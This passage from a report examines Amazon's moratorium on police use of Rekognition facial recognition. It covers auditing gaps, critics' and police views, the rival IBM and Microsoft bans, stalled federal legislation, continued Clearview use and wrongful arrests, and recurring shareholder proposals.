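Amazon does not appear to have published an audit of the moratorium, a count of its police customers, or any case in which it blocked or closed a police account for breaking the rule. It has some of the information it would need. Engadget reported that Amazon cited its "billing records" when it denied the sale to VisionLabs. Amazon could search the same records for police departments and publish the number that still pay for Rekognition.

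Without such figures, outsiders depend mainly on what public bodies disclose. The Justice Department's inventory revealed Project Tyr, but it covers only that department, not city police forces. It is also incomplete. The department's *AI Inventory* page notes that some information was withheld from the 2024 edition as sensitive for law enforcement. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reports similar gaps in the 2025 edition.

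Public records laws also apply to local police. Five days after Amazon's announcement, the journalist Todd Feathers asked Washington County for its Rekognition contracts and its recent emails with Amazon. The emails sought in his request, *Rekognition contracts and communications* (2020), could show whether Amazon had cut off the sheriff's access, told him to stop, or left the decision to him. But each request covers only one agency, and it helps to know which agency to ask.

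Small-scale use would be particularly hard to find. Washington County had paid only a few dollars a month for Rekognition, which could easily go unnoticed in a larger cloud bill. The public disclosure that the Service Terms require would not help, because a police force breaking the ban would be unlikely to make it.

An independent auditor with access to AWS's records could check compliance much better, by listing the accounts that belong to police departments and seeing which of them had used face comparison. The auditor would still have to ask the police why they ran each search, because whether a search breaks the ban depends on its purpose, and the software performs the same comparison for a missing child as for a robbery suspect. If police used another company's product built on Rekognition, the account would be in that company's name, and the auditor would need that company's records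 too.

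## Was the ban enough, and what did it change?

Amazon's ban has lasted longer than many critics expected, but it has probably changed little about American policing. Police have continued to use facial recognition from other companies, and their searches on Clearview AI doubled between 2022 and 2023. Amazon said it was giving Congress time to write rules for the technology, but Congress has not passed them.

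### What critics objected to

Within a day of the ban, Evan Greer, deputy director of Fight for the Future, called it "nothing more than a public relations stunt", Thorbecke reported. Greer predicted that Amazon would spend the year making its software more accurate, then lobby for weak rules that would let it profit.

The year ended without any federal rules, and Amazon extended the ban instead of letting it lapse. The extension is evidence that the company wasn't only waiting for the protests to fade. But it is weak evidence that Amazon acted on principle, because the company had few known police customers and so gave up little by keeping the ban.

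By May 2021 the critics were more worried that Amazon could reverse the ban. A week before the extension, Fight for the Future, MediaJustice and other groups had launched a campaign called "Eyes on Amazon" to make it permanent. Greer complained that Amazon could "flip the switch" at any time, Common Dreams reported. The terms did allow that, although Amazon has not ended the ban in the five years since.

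Greer also objected to leaving such a dangerous technology to "the whims of corporations". ACLU lawyer Nathan Freed Wessler made a similar point, saying the group was "glad" of the extension but asking governments to end police use "regardless which company is selling it" (ACLU, 2021). Even a company that everyone trusts can bind only its own customers. Amazon's ban also does not give people whom police wrongly arrest a right to sue, which a law could do.

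Ring, Amazon's doorbell business, drew separate criticism for its partnerships with police. It had more than 2,000 when Greer called for an end to them in 2021. By November 2023 it had partnerships with more than 2,600 police departments, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2024), in which the group urged Amazon shareholders to demand more scrutiny of the company's customers. Ring announced in 2024 that it would disable the feature police used to ask owners for video, but police could still obtain recordings with a warrant, or directly from Amazon in an emergency.

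These partnerships do not breach the moratorium, since handing over a video is not face comparison, but they show how little of Amazon's work with police the moratorium affects. A detective can take footage from a Ring doorbell and search for a face in it with another company's software. In June 2020 Ring denied that it was considering adding facial recognition to its products. It has since announced that it will, and shareholders complained about this in a proposal for Amazon's 2026 meeting, *Report on the alignment of sale and deployment of artificial intelligence*, which is listed in a database kept by PRI, an investor network. The moratorium does not stop a homeowner from using facial recognition on a doorbell.

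### The case for regulation, and for police use

Amazon opposed legal bans on facial recognition even while it maintained its own. "New technology should not be banned or condemned because of its potential misuse," the company wrote in a position statement. According to McGrath's *Why Amazon’s indefinite ban on facial recognition isn’t a real win*, Michael Punke, AWS's head of public policy, instead wanted rules that included signs telling people when cameras were collecting facial data, respect for the constitutional limits on searches, and human review of any decision that might violate someone's civil rights. In 2022 Amazon's board added that people could misuse mobile phones and cameras too.

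This position is consistent if the moratorium is a stopgap until regulation arrives. But the comparison with phones does not address objections to what police have already done. Wessler said that by May 2021, face recognition had led to the false arrest of several Black men.

Andy Jassy, who ran AWS when it imposed the ban, had defended police use four months earlier. He told the television programme *Frontline* that governments and public safety organisations needed "the most sophisticated modern technology that exists", according to CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year*. He credited facial recognition with reuniting hundreds of missing children with their parents. He said that most police departments followed Amazon's guidance, and that the company would cut off any that used the software irresponsibly.

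If Jassy was right, Amazon could have dealt with misuse one customer at a time. Instead, in June it barred all police departments from using Rekognition, including those that had used it carefully, and did not explain what had changed. Amazon later extended the ban even though Jassy, its incoming chief executive, was not a sceptic of police use.

Police representatives were less pleased. Bill Johnson, who directed the National Association of Police Organizations, told McGrath that Amazon was "pandering to public opinion" while still making money by storing officers' body-camera footage. He argued that a match is only a lead, and that a detective, judge or jury must decide whether the software was right.

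In 2023 an assistant police chief in Miami said that Clearview had helped solve several murder cases. His team used it about 450 times a year and, he said, did not make arrests on a match alone. If he is right, this is a real benefit, although his account does not show how many of the murders detectives would have solved without the software.

Other forces have been less careful. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) cites a Washington Post investigation into officers who arrested the software's most likely match without first investigating. Guariglia's organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wants to ban police use even if the software is accurate. But the newspaper's findings are also a problem for Johnson's argument, because human review protects a suspect only if someone does it.

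### How Amazon's ban compared with IBM's and Microsoft's

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all announced restrictions in the same week. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to Congress on 8 June that the company opposed using facial recognition for mass surveillance or racial profiling. After Amazon's announcement two days later, the ACLU urged Microsoft to follow. Biometric Update reported that 250 Microsoft employees had also written to the company asking it to cancel police contracts. On 11 June, Microsoft announced its own ban.

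| Company | What it stopped | For whom | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Offering facial recognition software | All customers | No end date |
| Amazon | Use of its facial recognition | Police, with exceptions | One year, later "until further notice" |
| Microsoft | Sales of facial recognition | Police | Until a federal law regulates it |

IBM's decision was the broadest, because it stopped selling a kind of product that Amazon and Microsoft still sold to customers other than the police. Microsoft's ban differed from Amazon's mainly in how it could end. Amazon's would expire after a set period even if Congress did nothing, while Microsoft's would continue until Congress acted. Amazon dropped its time limit in 2021, so its ban would also continue if Congress did nothing, though Amazon still set no condition for ending it.

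A shareholder proposal in Amazon's 2022 proxy statement described both rivals' policies as still in place. Congress has not met Microsoft's condition since then, so Microsoft's ban should still apply unless the company has changed its policy. Amazon's ban was still in its contract in May 2026.

### Congress had six years

Amazon wrote in June 2020 that Congress "appears ready" to regulate facial recognition. It had some reason to think so, because Democrats had just proposed the police reform bill that became known as the George Floyd Justice in Policing Act, which included some limits on the technology. The House passed the bill that month and again in March 2021, but the Senate never did.

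A stricter bill, the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, followed about two weeks after Amazon's announcement. It would have stopped federal agencies from using facial recognition. State and local police would have had to adopt a similar ban to receive money from the Byrne programme, which funds local law enforcement. Common Dreams' *Congress Introduces Legislation That Effectively Bans Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2020) noted that the bill's ban had no time limit.

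The sponsors mentioned the technology companies' pledges when they announced the bill (Office of Rep. Ayanna Pressley, *Reps. Pressley, Jayapal, Tlaib, Clarke & Sens. Markey, Merkley Announce Legislation*, 2020). The pledges may have helped them make their case, but the bill failed to advance in Congress. They reintroduced it in June 2021 (Biometric Update, *US federal lawmakers reintroduce biometric surveillance moratorium*) and again in March 2023 (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use of Facial*, 2023).

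On 25 September 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley and three members of the House introduced it again. According to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026), the new version would bar federal agencies from identifying people by face, voice or gait until Congress passed a law allowing it. Courts could not admit information that agencies collected in violation of the ban, and the people affected could sue. The bill would again tie some federal grants to similar state and local bans.

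The United States still had no comprehensive federal law on facial recognition when the sponsors reintroduced the bill. Judged by whether Congress used the time to write rules, Amazon's moratorium failed. Amazon cannot make Congress legislate, but it opposed the kind of ban that these lawmakers kept proposing.

The sponsors' concerns have also moved towards immigration enforcement. In 2026 they pointed to a mobile facial recognition app used by ICE and by Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the federal border agency. In February, Markey, Merkley and others had introduced a separate bill to stop both agencies from using facial recognition and make them delete the data they had collected, according to *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2026). Amazon's written ban would not normally apply to deportation work, so it does little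 about the use that now worries these lawmakers most.

By May 2021, the ACLU had counted 15 cities and towns, along with Virginia and Vermont, that had prohibited police use of facial recognition. Some, including San Francisco, had done so before Amazon announced its moratorium. Unlike Amazon's ban, these laws applied no matter which company supplied the software.

### Did police use of facial recognition fall?

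There is no sign that police use of facial recognition fell nationally after June 2020. American police ran more than a million searches on Clearview in 2022 and about twice as many in 2023. Its collection of images from the internet grew from about 10 billion in October 2021 to more than 70 billion by 2026. When Clearview settled a lawsuit by the ACLU in 2022, it agreed to restrict its American sales to government bodies, so it could still sell to police. It has since won contracts worth $9.2 million with ICE and $225,000 with CBP.

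Federal use was already widespread. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, reported in 2021 that 19 of the 24 agencies it surveyed used facial recognition in some form, though not necessarily for investigations.

Clearview's growth does not show that police switched to it because of Amazon's ban. A sheriff who lost Rekognition would more likely look for another tool to search the county's own mugshots than for one that searches the internet.

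No available evidence isolates the effect of Amazon's ban. To measure it, a researcher would need to know which police agencies used Rekognition before June 2020, and whether they then bought another product or stopped using facial recognition. Washington County suspended its use, but one case is weak evidence about the country. If Amazon was a minor supplier, as Clare Garvie's search of public records suggested, even a perfectly enforced ban could not have reduced police use of facial recognition nationwide by much.

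The ban may have had a larger effect by preventing future sales. Rekognition was cheap, and Amazon already stored body-camera video for police, so it was well placed to sell to many more departments. Without the ban, Amazon might have become a major supplier. This is plausible but hard to test, because there are no figures on how many departments would have signed up.

Wrongful arrests have also continued. In March 2026, news outlets reported that police in Fargo, North Dakota, had arrested a Tennessee woman for bank fraud after a Clearview match. She had never been to North Dakota, and there was evidence that she was shopping in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026) reported that the ACLU had filed two more wrongful-arrest suits that year, in Maryland in April and Florida in June, but did not name the software involved in either.

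The Fargo case shows the limits of a ban by one company. Amazon's ban didn't apply to the match, which was made with Clearview's software, but a law against police use of facial recognition would have covered it. Such cases don't show whether Amazon's ban prevented other wrongful arrests by keeping more police from using Rekognition.

### Shareholders kept asking

The moratorium did not satisfy Amazon's shareholder critics, who kept proposing a report on the risks of Rekognition. Support for the proposal grew at first. It won 31.9% of the vote in May 2020, just before the ban, according to Open MIC's *Amazon Rekognition Resolution 2021*, then 34.3% in 2021 (ICCR, 2022) and 40.7% in 2022.

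In 2022, shareholders cast about 151 million votes for the Rekognition proposal and 220 million against, excluding abstentions, according to Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2022). A separate proposal that year, for a report on how Amazon checks what its customers do with its technology, won 40.3%. Shareholders were restless about other subjects too, since five of the 15 proposals on the ballot won at least 40%.

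Amazon's board cited the moratorium when it argued against the proposal on customer checks. It said the moratorium was one of several steps the company had already taken to reduce misuse, and would give governments time to write rules. The board also said AWS had never received a report of Rekognition being misused in the way the proposal described.

Some investors drew the opposite conclusion from the ban. One, explaining in the PRI database its vote for a Rekognition proposal, called Amazon's decision a "de facto admission" that the technology could seriously harm human rights. Both sides had a point, because the moratorium reduced one risk but gave shareholders no information about how Amazon checked its other government customers.

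Investor Advocates for Social Justice made this argument in 2024, pointing out that Amazon had not stopped sales to other government agencies or to companies that might supply police. It weakened its case by stating as fact that the FBI used Amazon's facial recognition, but Project Tyr does not establish that it did.

ICCR recorded that support for the Rekognition proposal slipped to 37.4% in 2023. Support in 2024 was at most about 30%, the figure GeekWire reported for the most popular of that year's 14 proposals. Average support for shareholder proposals at Amazon had been falling since 2021, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean investors had become happier with the ban. Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) AGM 2025 summary* lists no Rekognition proposal among the topics, though one proposal concerned the board's oversight of AI and human rights.

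In 2026 Amazon kept a broader proposal off the ballot. The American Baptist Home Mission Societies had asked the board to report on whether the company's AI sales, including those to the Israeli military and the Department of Homeland Security, matched its own responsible AI policy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Block Investor Vote on AI Services for Israel, DHS* (2026). Amazon relied on a rule that requires repeat proposals to have won at least 5% support after one vote, 15% after two and 25% after three (Grogan-Fenn, *Amazon Shareholder Proposals*, 2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which had refused to let Amazon block the Rekognition proposals in 2019, did not object this time.
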